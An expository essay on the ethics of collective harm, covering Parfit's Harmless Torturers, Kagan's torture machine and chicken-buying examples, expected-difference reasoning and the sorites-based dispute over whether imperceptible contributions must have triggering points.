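# Imperceptible contributions to harms without sharp thresholds

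## Harms that many small acts produce together

In a collective harm case, enough acts of one kind produce a serious harm, though no single act seems to make a difference to it. Global warming and overfishing are standard examples. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) adds the example of a lawn that loses its beauty when enough people cut across it, though no one crossing changes how it looks. Such cases raise the question of what reason an individual has not to drive, fish or cross the lawn if that one act will change nothing. Philosophers mostly argue about this using invented cases, where they can stipulate exactly how little each act does.

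The most famous examples come from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit begins with a case he calls the Bad Old Days. A thousand torturers have one victim each, and every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his own victim's instrument a thousand times. No single turn changes the pain in a way the victim could notice, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. It is easy to explain what each torturer does wrong, because his thousand turns together cause that pain.

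In Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each used to turn the switch on one victim's instrument a thousand times. Parfit calls this period the Bad Old Days. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. Every instrument still gets a thousand turns, so the victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought each torturer still acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days. It is hard to explain why, because each can truthfully say of every victim that this person would have noticed no difference had he not pressed the button.

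The American philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, pared the case down to a single victim and a machine with a thousand identical switches, each under the control of a different person. With every switch off, no current runs and the victim feels no pain. With every switch on, the pain is tremendous, though it does no lasting damage. One switch adds so little current that the victim cannot tell whether it is on or off, however many others are already on. Suppose 778 people have flipped theirs. The victim is in considerable pain, and it feels exactly as it would with 777. (If a thousand switches are too few to make every step undetectable, Kagan lets the reader have ten thousand, or a million.)

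Kagan's version differs from Parfit's in two important ways. Kagan's victim starts in no pain, rather than in mild pain like Parfit's victims, so his series runs from clearly painless to clearly agonising. Kagan's version also has only one victim, so a torturer's tiny effects can't add up across many people. If pain can grow imperceptibly, each Harmless Torturer causes a large total amount of suffering by adding a little to each of a thousand people, whereas a person at one of Kagan's switches would add, on average, a thousandth of one person's agony.

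### Drops of water and baked beans

Parfit also gave a case about benefits, in which a thousand wounded men lie in the desert with intensely painful thirst. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. The cart will go out to the men, who will share the water equally, so each pint adds a thousandth of a pint to each man's share.

Parfit stipulated that the water would relieve the men's thirst but do nothing for their health, because relief from suffering is the kind of benefit that most plausibly has to be felt to count. He also granted that a man might notice the difference between no water and a thousandth of a pint, so he put a hundred pints in the cart at the outset and asked about the other nine hundred altruists. A man who will drink a tenth of a pint anyway cannot detect another thousandth. Surely the nine hundred should still pour in their pints,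 yet each of them can point out that his own pint will leave every man feeling the same.

The only correct description of what one altruist does is that he gives a thousand men a thousandth of a pint each. Parfit would reject the claim that each pint amounts to one man's full drink, because no man gets a pint who would otherwise have gone without.

The structure is the same whether the acts do harm or good. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky therefore calls both "collective harm", while admitting that the label is a little misleading.

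Parfit wrote that his Harmless Torturers case "derives entirely" from an example by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, whose paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" came out in 1975 and later appeared in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch and eats it. The following week they mean to do it again but have developed scruples. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody gets any noticeable pleasure from a single bean, so one bandit proposes that each of them take one bean from each bowl. The bandits eat as much as they did the week before and leave the bowls just as empty, but they go home pleased because each believes he has hurt no one.

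Glover thought the bandits had confused two kinds of threshold. An election has what he called an absolute threshold. Against an opponent with 1,000 votes, a candidate with 999 loses and one with 1,001 wins, and a vote that does not tip the balance has no effect on the result. In an electricity shortage, by contrast, someone who leaves a heater on when everyone has been asked to save power may keep the whole community in the dark for a hundredth of a second longer. This effect is real but falls below what Glover called the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference people can notice. For harms of this second kind, he proposed a principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts like mine to make a detectable difference, I have caused a hundredth of that detectable harm, so the bandits are wrong to count their individual harm as zero.

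Glover himself had a qualm about this view. If only one person in the country has a heater on, the tiny effects never add up to anything noticeable, and Glover was inclined to count the harm as zero. The same act, with the same physical effect, is then harmful or harmless depending on what other people are doing. He thought this would look paradoxical only to someone who assumes that the usefulness of an act never depends on how others behave.

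That seems fair, but Kagan objects to any method that assigns each person a fraction of what a group brings about, because that fraction may have no connection with what the person's own act changes. If five people save 25 lives together when four would have been enough, equal shares credit each rescuer with five lives. The fifth should then stay, even if he could leave and save someone else who will otherwise die. Glover restricted his principle to harms that come in degrees, so the rescue is not a direct counterexample to it. Still, anyone who cares about the difference an act makes will want to know that the hundredth part is a difference the act makes, and not just a fair share of the blame.

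### The difficulty for act consequentialism

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong when some available alternative would have had better results. Kagan illustrates it with a factory owner who releases poisonous waste into a stream. A girl in the village downstream drinks the water and dies. If the owner had disposed of the waste safely, the girl would have lived, so the act was wrong. The test compares what happens given the act with what would have happened without it. It doesn't matter whether the owner counts as the direct cause of the death.

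Critics of consequentialism usually object that it permits too much, such as harming one person for the greater good of others. Consequentialists can accept this, because following their principle in such cases does bring about the best outcome, and they claim to care only about outcomes.

Collective harm cases are more awkward for consequentialism. Kagan imagines a factory with a chimney so tall that the wind scatters its toxin over a huge area, and nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one plant. One molecule more or less never affects anyone's health, but there are thousands of such factories, and many people fall ill. If any one owner stopped polluting, just as many people would be sick and his profit would be somewhat smaller. By the consequentialist's test, then, he does nothing wrong by polluting, and might even do slightly wrong by stopping. Yet the pollution seems objectionable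 only because of its results, not because it breaks a promise or violates a right. If consequentialism gives the wrong answer here, it does so in the kind of case it should handle best.

### The no-difference argument

The rigorous version of the owner's excuse is the no-difference argument, on which an act is permissible if it is guaranteed to leave no one worse off. Elga (2023) sets out this argument to refute it in *Against the no-difference argument*. For Kagan's machine, where level 778 means that 778 switches are on, the argument runs as follows.

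1. The victim cannot tell any level of the machine from the next level up.
2. One level is worse for the victim than another only if the victim can tell the two apart.
3. So no level is worse than the level just below it.
4. Whatever the other people do, flipping one's own switch raises the level by exactly one.
5. So, whatever the other people do, flipping one's own switch does not make the victim worse off.
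6. When nothing but the victim's well-being is at stake, an act that leaves the victim no worse off, whatever the others do, is permissible.
7. So flipping one's own switch is permissible.

All thousand people can run through these lines, and if all of them act on the conclusion the victim ends up in agony.

Line 3 is the claim Elga calls No Threshold. Line 1 concerns what the victim can detect, while line 3 concerns how badly off the victim is, so the argument needs line 2 to get from "cannot be told apart" to "is not worse". Elga describes line 2 as an unstated principle, and it is easy to miss. For some kinds of harm, there is little reason to accept it. Kagan grants that a good life may involve more than how it feels from the inside, and that these other goods could plausibly shrink by amounts nobody notices.

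Pain is the best case for line 2, which partly explains why so many examples in this literature involve torturers. Kagan doubts that it makes sense to speak of an imperceptible increase in pain. When a torturer raises the current, the victim's neurons may fire faster, but Kagan does not see why either change should matter if the victim feels the same. Parfit disagreed, arguing that a pain is worse when the person minds it more, and that someone can mind a pain slightly more without being able to notice the change. He pointed out that people make small mistakes about many of their other experiences, and he saw no reason why pain should be different. Neither philosopher's intuition settles the matter, and much of the later debate consists of attempts to move beyond this disagreement.

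Others dispute line 6 instead of line 3. Nefsky likewise divides replies to the problem into those that deny that the single act makes no difference and those that accept that it makes none but look for another reason against the act, such as fairness.

The no-difference argument includes the words "whatever the other people do", which a looser argument omits. Gunnemyr formulates the looser argument like this: if an outcome will occur whether or not I act in a certain way, I have no reason connected with that outcome to act in that way; the outcome will occur whether or not I do; so I have no such reason. A voter in a landslide can use this argument, since her candidate will win with or without her. But she cannot use the no-difference argument, because her vote would have decided the election if the other voters had split evenly. The person at the torture machine makes a much stronger claim,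 that his switch would make no difference however many of the others were turned, from 0 to 999.

### Triggers and heaps

We can better judge whether he is entitled to that claim if we separate the harm from the underlying magnitude, which the cases don't distinguish. The underlying magnitude is the measurable quantity that each act changes, such as the current in the machine, the water in the cart, or the fish left in a lake. Everyone agrees that every switch raises the current, but they disagree about how the pain depends on the current, and measuring the current cannot settle that.

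A triggering case is a collective harm case with at least one exact number of acts at which one more makes things worse. An election that the worse candidate may win is a clear example. Most votes for that candidate change nothing, but at one count, one more vote makes that candidate win. A single case may have several such points, and Kagan allows for harms that arrive in stages, each with its own trigger.

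In what Nefsky calls a nontriggering case, there is supposed to be no such number. The standard candidate is the torture machine, whose victim goes from no pain to agony even though no single switch seems to make things worse. Whether any case really has this structure is disputed, and Kagan himself ends up arguing that none does. The victim's inability to detect any single step does not settle the question unless one has already accepted line 2.

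Some cases are hard to classify. Kagan imagines a village that lives off a small lake. If each fisher keeps to a fixed catch, the fish can replenish their numbers indefinitely, but if several dozen people take one extra fish each, the population crashes. He groups this case with the elections because, at some unknown point, somebody takes one fish too many. But "large enough to replenish itself" sounds like a description that could gradually stop applying as the stock shrinks, with no single fish making the difference. If so, the lake would belong with the torture machine.

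A word is vague when it has borderline cases and no apparent sharp boundary, as "bald", "tall" and "heap" do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle about such words to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain never seems to turn something less than a heap into a heap, so two grains do not make one either, and nor do three. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap, which is false. The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap.

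The argument depends on a sorites series, which is a series of tiny steps between a case where a term clearly applies and one where it clearly does not, with no step that seems to cross the boundary. Kagan's machine gives such a series for the term "in pain". The victim is clearly not in pain at level 0 and clearly in pain at level 1,000, but no single switch seems to take the victim from one condition to the other.

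Parfit saw the connection and worked it through for the water cart. Suppose that thirst cannot ease by an amount too small to notice. Then each man's thirst with 101 pints in the cart is at least as bad as with 100, with 102 it is at least as bad as with 101, and so on up to a thousand. If "at least as bad as" is transitive, a man who drinks a whole pint is no better off than one who drinks a tenth of it. That is absurd, so one of the two assumptions must be false. Parfit gave up the first and accepted that relief can be imperceptible. Anyone who keeps it has to deny that "at least as bad as" is transitive, and say that no single step makes the men's thirst less bad although the whole series does. Believing in nontriggering cases of this kind requires accepting this, and some philosophers are willing to do so. Theories of vagueness differ on whether a sorites series can lack a sharp step,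 and Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, applies them to the dispute between Kagan and Nefsky.

The answer matters because the usual consequentialist defence relies on there being a trigger, even if no one knows where it lies. A voter who does not know how the others will vote has some small chance of deciding the election, and a small chance of preventing a great harm may well justify voting. Similarly, a person at the torture machine does not know how many of the other switches are on, and he can assign a probability to every number from 0 to 999. But if the case is nontriggering, he would add no harm at any of those numbers, so the expected harm of flipping his switch is zero whatever probabilities he assigns. If he gets some small enjoyment from flipping it, the expected value favours doing so, as Kagan concedes for any case in which no act could trigger the harm.

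## How expected difference counts a small contribution

An act's expected difference is the sum of the harm it would add in each possible situation, weighted by that situation's probability. Consequentialists use it to judge contributions that will almost certainly change nothing. In an early example from 1980, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote that utilitarians should value a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens as much as the certainty of saving ten (quoted in Budolfson 2018, *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*).

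### Twenty-five chickens to a crate

Kagan illustrates the reasoning with a shopper buying chicken from a butcher. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the shopper gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. The butcher pays no attention to individual customers, but he must keep some count of sales to know how many chickens to order. Suppose chickens come in crates of 25, and he orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. He places no order after selling 7, 13 or 23 chickens, but the 25th sale makes him order 25 more from the farm.

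A shopper who does not know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more and a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale. Since that harm outweighs the pleasure of the meal, the purchase is wrong on a consequentialist view.

The size of the crate doesn't affect the expected harm of a purchase. If every T purchases trigger an order for T chickens, each purchase has a 1/T chance of causing T chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is 1/T × T, or one chicken's suffering, whatever T is. Kagan thinks the number of chickens ordered must roughly match the number sold, because a butcher who ordered too few would run out, and one who ordered too many would accumulate unsold chickens.

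Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, imagine a restaurant whose manager tortures and kills one puppy, to extract a flavouring, for every ten orders of a chocolate mousse. Each order has a 0.1 chance of causing one puppy's death. The expected harm of an order is therefore a tenth of what the puppy suffers, and it outweighs the benefit of choosing the mousse over a vegan chocolate bar only if the puppy's suffering is more than ten times as great as that benefit. Aylsworth and Pham conclude that the argument from thresholds cannot give a fully general prescription. That is a fair warning against treating any chance of harm as decisive, though a consequentialist would expect the answer to depend on the stakes.

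Kagan also corrects his own talk of "the 25th customer". Suppose exactly 25 people buy a chicken today. If any one of them had stayed away, the butcher would have sold 24 and ordered nothing, so the first customer made as much difference as the last. Now suppose 67 people buy one. The 50th sale prompted the second crate, but without that customer the next one would have made the 50th purchase. The butcher would have sold 66 chickens and still ordered two crates, so on such a day nobody's purchase makes a difference.

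A shopper's purchase, then, makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, regardless of the shopper's place in the queue. A shopper with no special information should think the total equally likely to be a multiple of 25, one more than a multiple, and so on up to 24 more. The chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25, and the expected harm is still one chicken's suffering.

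### Adding up the steps

The reasoning extends to harms that arrive in any pattern. Let n be the number of people who could act, including oneself, and let H(k) be the harm when k of them act. If k other people act, then acting as well raises the harm from H(k) to H(k + 1). Write P(k) for the probability that exactly k others act. The expected difference is the sum, for every k from 0 to n − 1, of

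P(k) × [H(k + 1) − H(k)].

Now suppose that every number of other participants from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely, so that each P(k) is 1/n. The sum becomes

(1/n) × {[H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(n) − H(n − 1)]}.

H(1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So does every other term up to H(n − 1), and all of these cancel. What remains is

expected difference = [H(n) − H(0)]/n.

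In this example, a thousand people each flip a switch, and the switches together cause 1,000 units of harm. If all the harm arrives at one switch, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1,000 units, so the expected difference is 1 unit. If it arrives in ten steps of 100 units, each person has a 10 in 1,000 chance of adding 100 units, again an expected 1 unit. If it rises equally with each switch, each person adds 1 unit for certain. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) makes the point informally that many very small differences and a few large triggers have much the same expected utility.

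Nye's *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* applies the formula to Parfit's Harmless Torturers. The expected effect of each torturer's button on each victim is a thousandth of the difference between no pain and agony. Since the button acts on a thousand victims, its total expected harm equals that of taking one victim from no pain to agony.

A thousandth share is an average of the differences the act might make. It may look like one of Glover's equal shares, but it changes when the agent learns more. If the fifth person in Kagan's rescue knows that the other four are already there, her expected difference is zero, as Kagan wanted.

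If every level is equally likely and each participant gets the same benefit from acting, the expected harm of one act exceeds that benefit exactly when the total harm exceeds the total benefit. An individual act therefore fails the test exactly when it would be worse for everyone to act than for nobody to.

Nefsky objects that this excuses some torturers. With only one victim, each of a thousand torturers does so little expected harm that even a nice back massage might outweigh it. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) replies that whether it does depends on details such as how long the pain lasts, since a tiny increase that persists for decades could easily outweigh a short massage. And if each massage does outweigh the expected harm, then a thousand massages together outweigh the agony. Many people will find that hard to accept, but they would find it just as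 hard if a single torturer controlled all the switches and handed out the massages. The difficulty comes from weighing small benefits to many people against one person's agony, and has little to do with how small each contribution is.

Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* describes a more exotic limit, in which infinitely many people each have a switch. Everyone spends eternity in heaven if finitely many people flip their switches, and in hell if infinitely many do. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person's expected difference is zero. There is no last level n at which the sum could end. Hedden doubts that anyone has a considered judgement about such a case, and defends the appeal to expected value only for finite ones.

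For harms without sharp thresholds, the calculation requires a definite amount of harm at each level and a probability for each level, but not one large trigger. Disputes about chickens are mostly about the probabilities, while disputes about the torture machine are about the amounts of harm.

### When some levels are likelier than others

Equal likelihood is a strong assumption, and ignorance of what others will do is not enough to justify it. Suppose each of the other 999 people at the torture machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip their switch. The total will probably be close to 500. The chance that exactly 499 flip their switches is about 2.5 per cent, so if all the harm occurs at the 500th switch, the expected difference is about 25 units. If it occurs at the 600th, the expected difference is less than a millionth of a unit.

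Kagan describes an exception in which a shopper gets a telephone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption. The caller proves that the butcher reorders at exact multiples of 25 and will sell exactly 66 other chickens today. One more purchase makes 67, which doesn't trigger a reorder, so the expected harm is zero and any pleasure in the meal is enough reason to buy. Kagan accepts this result, leaving aside any effect the purchase has on what other people eat. If the caller had proved that the number was 74, the same purchase would have been the 75th and would certainly have caused the deaths of 25 more chickens.

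In the case of the thousand switches, the pattern of harm affects the expected difference when the levels are not equally likely. Each column below stands for a different belief about how many other switches are on, and each entry gives the expected difference in units of harm.

| Pattern of harm | 0 to 999, equally likely | 400 to 599, equally likely | 0 to 399, equally likely | Exactly 450 | Exactly 499 |
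|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units at the 500th switch | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 units at every 100th switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 unit at every switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the straight line gives the same expected difference whatever one believes about the total. The evenly spaced steps give nearly the same result, as long as one's uncertainty about the total spans a few steps, so the chicken example needs a weaker assumption than the general formula. The shopper may have a good idea of how many chickens the butcher sells in a day, provided she has no idea how far the total will be from a multiple of 25.

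Budolfson argues that real consumers often know they are far from any trigger. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 next time only if he sold more than 18,000. One purchase has far less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding those 5,000 shirts. Real supply chains have similar buffers, such as unsold meat made into dog food. Hedden replies that buffers move the thresholds without removing them, and generally make a response larger when they make it rarer. Real shoppers, unlike Budolfson's customer, know neither the threshold nor the usual sales, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the long-run thresholds.

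Hedden's reply depends on ignorance, so it matters how much ignorance is enough. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022) offers a calculation that begins with large changes in demand, for which there are data. On one published estimate, a million extra chicken purchases in the United States would lead farms to raise about 760,000 more birds, an average of about 0.76 per purchase. The increase is less than a million because extra demand raises the price and some other people buy less.

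Isaacs and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the expected effect of a single purchase. Let A be the average effect per purchase of N extra purchases, let b be an upper bound on that average at any level of demand, and let t measure how concentrated the shopper's probabilities are. For probabilities with a single peak, t is roughly the probability that the total falls within a band N chickens wide around the peak. If production never falls when purchases rise, one purchase adds at least A − bt chickens in expectation.

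Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a shopper who is about 95 per cent sure that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens in the year. With N at one million, t is 0.04. If b is 2, the bound is 0.76 − 2 × 0.04, or 0.68 chickens. They say this figure should not be taken literally. But the bound holds however jagged the curve relating production to purchases is, because the shopper does not know where on the curve she is.

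A shopper would need very precise knowledge of total sales to bring the expected difference close to zero. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that changes its monthly order only if sales fall below the equivalent of 995,000 chickens or rise above a million. For one purchase to add less than a thousandth of a chicken in expectation, the customer would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that the total lay between 996,000 and 999,000. Nobody knows the national market that precisely. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* adds that someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons should be especially unsure how many others are about to do the same.

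Budolfson also suggests that the effect of one purchase gets lost as orders pass from shop to wholesaler to farm. Isaacs and colleagues reply with a supply chain in which shops send orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers by skywriting, and each message has a 10 per cent chance of arriving. Only one order in a hundred reaches the farm, so the expected effect of a single purchase falls a hundredfold. But the average effect per purchase across a million purchases falls by the same factor, and market data show no such drop.

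Budolfson is right, as Hedden concedes, that no argument can show without empirical evidence that one person's expected difference equals the average. But for chickens, the evidence favours an expected difference not far below the average.

### When a level may have no definite harm

This does not remove the worry about vague harms, because vagueness can make the amounts of harm indefinite but not the probabilities. The number of switches on at the torture machine is always definite, but how badly off the victim is at that level may not be.

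The 999 intermediate levels cancel in the derivation only if each one, such as H(499), stands for the same definite amount when it is added as when it is subtracted. This requirement is easy to overlook because the final formula contains only H(n) and H(0), the two clear ends of the series.

Imprecision in the butcher's ordering does not cause this problem. Kagan allows that the butcher may not count exactly, and may order a crate whenever he sees that around 25 chickens have gone. On any given day he still either places the order or doesn't, and a definite number of birds suffer. A shopper can account for his imprecision by adjusting her probabilities. But if there is no fact about how much worse level 499 is than level 498, she has nothing to assign probabilities to.

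Steps that add nothing cannot sum to 1,000 units, so anyone who accepts both No Threshold and the victim's agony must reject the formula and deny that each level has its own number. They can still compare neighbouring levels directly, which gives an expected difference of zero where the formula gives 1 unit. The two sides can reach these different answers even if they agree on every probability.

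Isaacs and colleagues ask those who rely on vagueness for a model detailed enough to calculate the expected effect of one purchase and of many. Nye argues that the formula still applies even if the harms in the middle are vague, while Kagan argues that every collective harm has a trigger. If Kagan is right, and no switch ever reduces the pain, then the expected difference cannot be zero for anyone who gives every level some probability.

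## Whether every such harm must have a triggering point

Kagan argues that harms that consist in how something feels must have a trigger. At least one switch in the torture machine must change what the victim feels, he says, however finely one divides the current. He regards this as a conceptual truth that needs no experimental support. Nefsky calls replies of this kind "denying the description".

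### The victim's answers

Kagan argues by reductio, assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove and deriving a contradiction. His argument concerns how the victim would answer the question "Are you in pain?" at each level of the machine.

1. At level 0 the victim would answer "no".
2. At level 1,000 he would answer "yes".
3. Suppose that every level feels the same to him as the level just below it.
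4. If two levels feel the same, he would give the same answer at both.
5. So he would answer "no" at level 1, therefore also at level 2, and so on up to level 1,000.
6. This contradicts line 2, so the supposition in line 3 is false. At least one level feels different from the level just below it.

Lines 1 and 2 alone guarantee that the answer changes somewhere. A series of answers that begins with "no" and ends with "yes" must contain a "no" followed immediately by a different answer, even if the victim goes back and forth in between. Line 4 needs the closest scrutiny because it is the only line that connects the victim's answers with the victim's feelings.

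Kagan credits Alastair Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) with a similar, earlier idea. He also mentions *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997) by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, which he learned of only after finishing his own essay. According to Gunnemyr, the victim in Norcross's version screams when he is in pain, instead of answering a question.

The levels have to be alternatives, not stages that the victim passes through. Pain may get worse the longer it lasts, so if somebody turned the current up gradually, level 67 might feel worse than level 66 only because the victim had been suffering for longer. Following a correction from the philosopher Caspar Hare, Kagan therefore asks how the victim would answer if he were at one level instead of another. This is also the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to flip a switch.

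The victim can hedge before his answer changes from a firm "no" to a firm "yes", and Kagan expects him to. The victim might first confidently deny that he is in pain, then deny it with less confidence, then say he isn't sure, and later report a very mild discomfort that he would not call pain. There must still be a first level at which he no longer gives the confident "no" of level 0.

The change could be smaller still. The victim might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one level and eleven times at the next. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would have to ask about 15,000 times at each level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift, so a victim who compares the two levels once or twice could easily miss it. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, credits Arntzenius and McCarthy with a probabilistic argument along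 these lines. Such an argument works without a first "yes". If the chance of a "yes" rises from 0 at level 0 to 1 at level 1,000, it rises by a thousandth per switch on average, so at least one switch must raise it by a thousandth or more.

Kagan also extends the argument to any two levels the victim can tell apart. He describes level 100 as mild discomfort and level 500 as considerable discomfort. If the argument works between levels 0 and 1,000, it also works between 0 and 100, between 100 and 500, and between 500 and 1,000. So at least three switches change what the victim feels, and dividing the series more finely would reveal more. The conclusion is less strange than it first sounds, since no single switch has to take the victim from comfort to agony.

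### What a forced answer can show

In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Nefsky rejects the inference from a change in the victim's answer to a change in what he feels. As Gunnemyr explains her objection, the pain grows in a fine-grained way but the question allows only two answers. The victim has to switch from "no" to "yes" at some point, but his experience need not change at that point.

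Nefsky compares him to a machine that registers voltage only in whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage a nanovolt at a time. Once the voltage is within the machine's margin of error of one kilovolt, the reading could change from 0 to 1 at any moment. Nefsky thinks it would be a mistake to attribute the change to the last nanovolt. Some mechanical or environmental fluctuation probably made the reading change just then, and it might have changed without that nanovolt.

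*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* replies that this confuses the last increase with the increase on which the reading depended. Suppose the voltage is 250 nanovolts short of a kilovolt, and a passing error makes the machine register 400 nanovolts too many. The machine then reads 1 kilovolt. It would have done so without the last nanovolt, but not without the last 151. With the error held fixed, there is an exact voltage at which one nanovolt less would have left the reading at 0. The last nanovolt is like one purchase on the day the butcher sells 67 chickens.

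That is a good reply for the reading. Applied to the victim, it shows that some number of switches would change his answer, which Nefsky need not deny. She questions whether the switch that changes his answer also changes what he feels. A tiny change in his nerves might change a borderline answer without affecting what he feels. The blog post extends the reply to the pain itself, on the ground that if some other factor would have triggered the increase in pain anyway, an earlier increase in voltage must have been responsible. But this assumes that pain, like a reading, increases at a definite point, which is the very assumption in dispute.

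Kagan foresees part of this objection, namely that different answers show only that neighbouring levels differ in some way, which nobody denied. He replies that the victim is giving an immediate, spontaneous report of how his experience feels. He thinks that if such reports differ in content, the experiences differ too, because that is part of what it means to report an observation.

This would be more convincing if people always gave the same answer to the same feeling, but Kagan's own refinement suggests that they may not. His victim reports discomfort ten times out of a hundred at a single level of current and denies it the other ninety. Either the feeling fluctuates while the current stays constant, or the victim sometimes describes the same feeling differently. If the second is true, a "no" at one level and a "yes" at the next don't show that the feeling changed. A lasting difference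 in how often he says "yes" is better evidence, since it shows that something affecting his answers depends on the current. That something is plausibly the feeling, but the concept of a report does not guarantee it.

### The argument without the answers

One can argue directly about the pain, without using the answers. At level 0 the victim is not in pain. Suppose he can never perceive the difference between one level and the next. Then if he is not in pain at one level, he is not in pain at the next. So he is not in pain at level 1,000, which is absurd. He must therefore be able to perceive at least one of the differences.

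Nefsky also objects to this version, in a passage that Gunnemyr quotes, because it treats "a sorites argument as though it were a simple reductio proof". The same method could be used to prove that one particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap. The contradiction shows that the argument contains a mistake but doesn't identify it. Kagan rejects the supposition that neighbouring levels are imperceptibly different. Others might reject the step from "no perceptible difference" to "no difference in whether he is in pain", or even deny that reasoning with vague words can be valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists of vagueness believe that such arguments have a defect we can discover, but they have proposed very different solutions.

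Gunnemyr points out that this objection does not prove Kagan's conclusion false. The objection undermines Kagan's proof that every case has a trigger, but it does not provide a case without one. Nefsky advises starting from the ordinary view, on which such cases seem possible, and asking whether Kagan gives us enough reason to abandon it.

Kagan noticed that his argument resembles the sorites, but he says in a footnote that it does not solve the paradox. The argument about heaps does not need the premise that one grain never makes a perceptible difference. If Kagan is right, it should not include that premise, because a few grains look different from a million.

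Suppose an observer sees every pile from one grain to a million and says whether each is a heap. At some point her answer must change. Kagan would conclude that two neighbouring piles look slightly different to her, but he would not conclude that the extra grain made a heap. These are separate claims, as stated in the footnote. Similarly, in the torture machine case, Kagan is looking for a switch that changes how the victim feels, which need not be the switch that puts the victim in pain.

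But this does not answer Nefsky. The argument without the answers reaches its modest conclusion by carrying the description "not in pain" from each level to the next, and "in pain" is as vague as "heap", so there may be no definite point at which pain begins. The footnote shows that Kagan can do without a sharp boundary for pain, but not that he can argue from a vague description without running into the paradox. The version that uses the answers has a different weakness, because although the answers change at a definite point, they may not track whether someone is in pain, which is what matters.

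### Whether "feels the same" carries over

Elsewhere Kagan makes the point without using either the answers or the words "in pain". He writes that not every level can feel like the one before it, because level 0 feels like no pain and level 1,000 feels like pain. This sounds almost undeniable, but it assumes that feeling the same is a transitive relation, meaning that if level 1 feels the same as level 0, and level 2 the same as level 1, then level 2 feels the same as level 0. Being the same height as someone is transitive, but living within a mile of someone is not, since a chain of neighbours can stretch across a country.

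Gunnemyr reports that, on the standard view, relations such as "looks the same as" and "tastes the same as" belong to the second kind. Nelson Goodman, David Armstrong and Michael Dummett all held this view. A simple model shows how it could be true. Suppose the victim can tell two levels apart only when they differ by at least 50 switches. Then he can never tell a level from its neighbour, and he cannot tell level 49 from level 0, but he can tell level 1,000 from level 0. This is consistent, because being unable to tell each level from the next does not imply being unable to tell the first from the last.

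Spiekermann uses this to defend the possibility of a case without a trigger. He imagines asking the victim after each switch whether this feels just like the last step, and whether he is in pain. The victim always answers "yes" to the first question, but his answer to the second changes from "no" to "yes" between one step and the next. Spiekermann thinks the victim has made no mistake. The victim notices that he has begun to feel pain, but cannot find the step at which it began. Spiekermann adds that this does not create a sorites paradox, because the claim that neighbouring levels feel the same is weaker than the claim that they are either both painful or both painless.

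The victim's two answers seem to conflict. If this step hurts and the last one did not, it is hard to see how the two steps could feel exactly alike. But the answers are compatible if "feels just like the last step" means only that he cannot tell the two apart.

Delia Graff Fara makes a similar point against the standard view in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001). If two things look the same, she says, then the way one looks is the way the other looks. Identity is transitive, so looking the same must be transitive too. On her view, people who think they have experienced a series in which all the neighbours look alike but the ends look different have misdescribed their experience. Diana Raffman also defended transitivity, in 2000. Gunnemyr says that before them almost no one had questioned the standard view except Frank Jackson and R. J. Pinkerton, in a 1973 paper. Rosanna Keefe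 replied in 2011 that there is no good reason to treat a sorites series of experiences differently from any other sorites series.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because "feels the same" has two meanings. It can mean that the victim cannot tell two levels apart by comparing them, and the 50-switch model shows that this relation need not be transitive. It can also mean that both levels share a single way of feeling, in which case Graff Fara's argument from identity applies. Kagan's short argument is valid only in the second sense, but the original stipulation, that the victim cannot tell whether one more switch is on, uses only the first.

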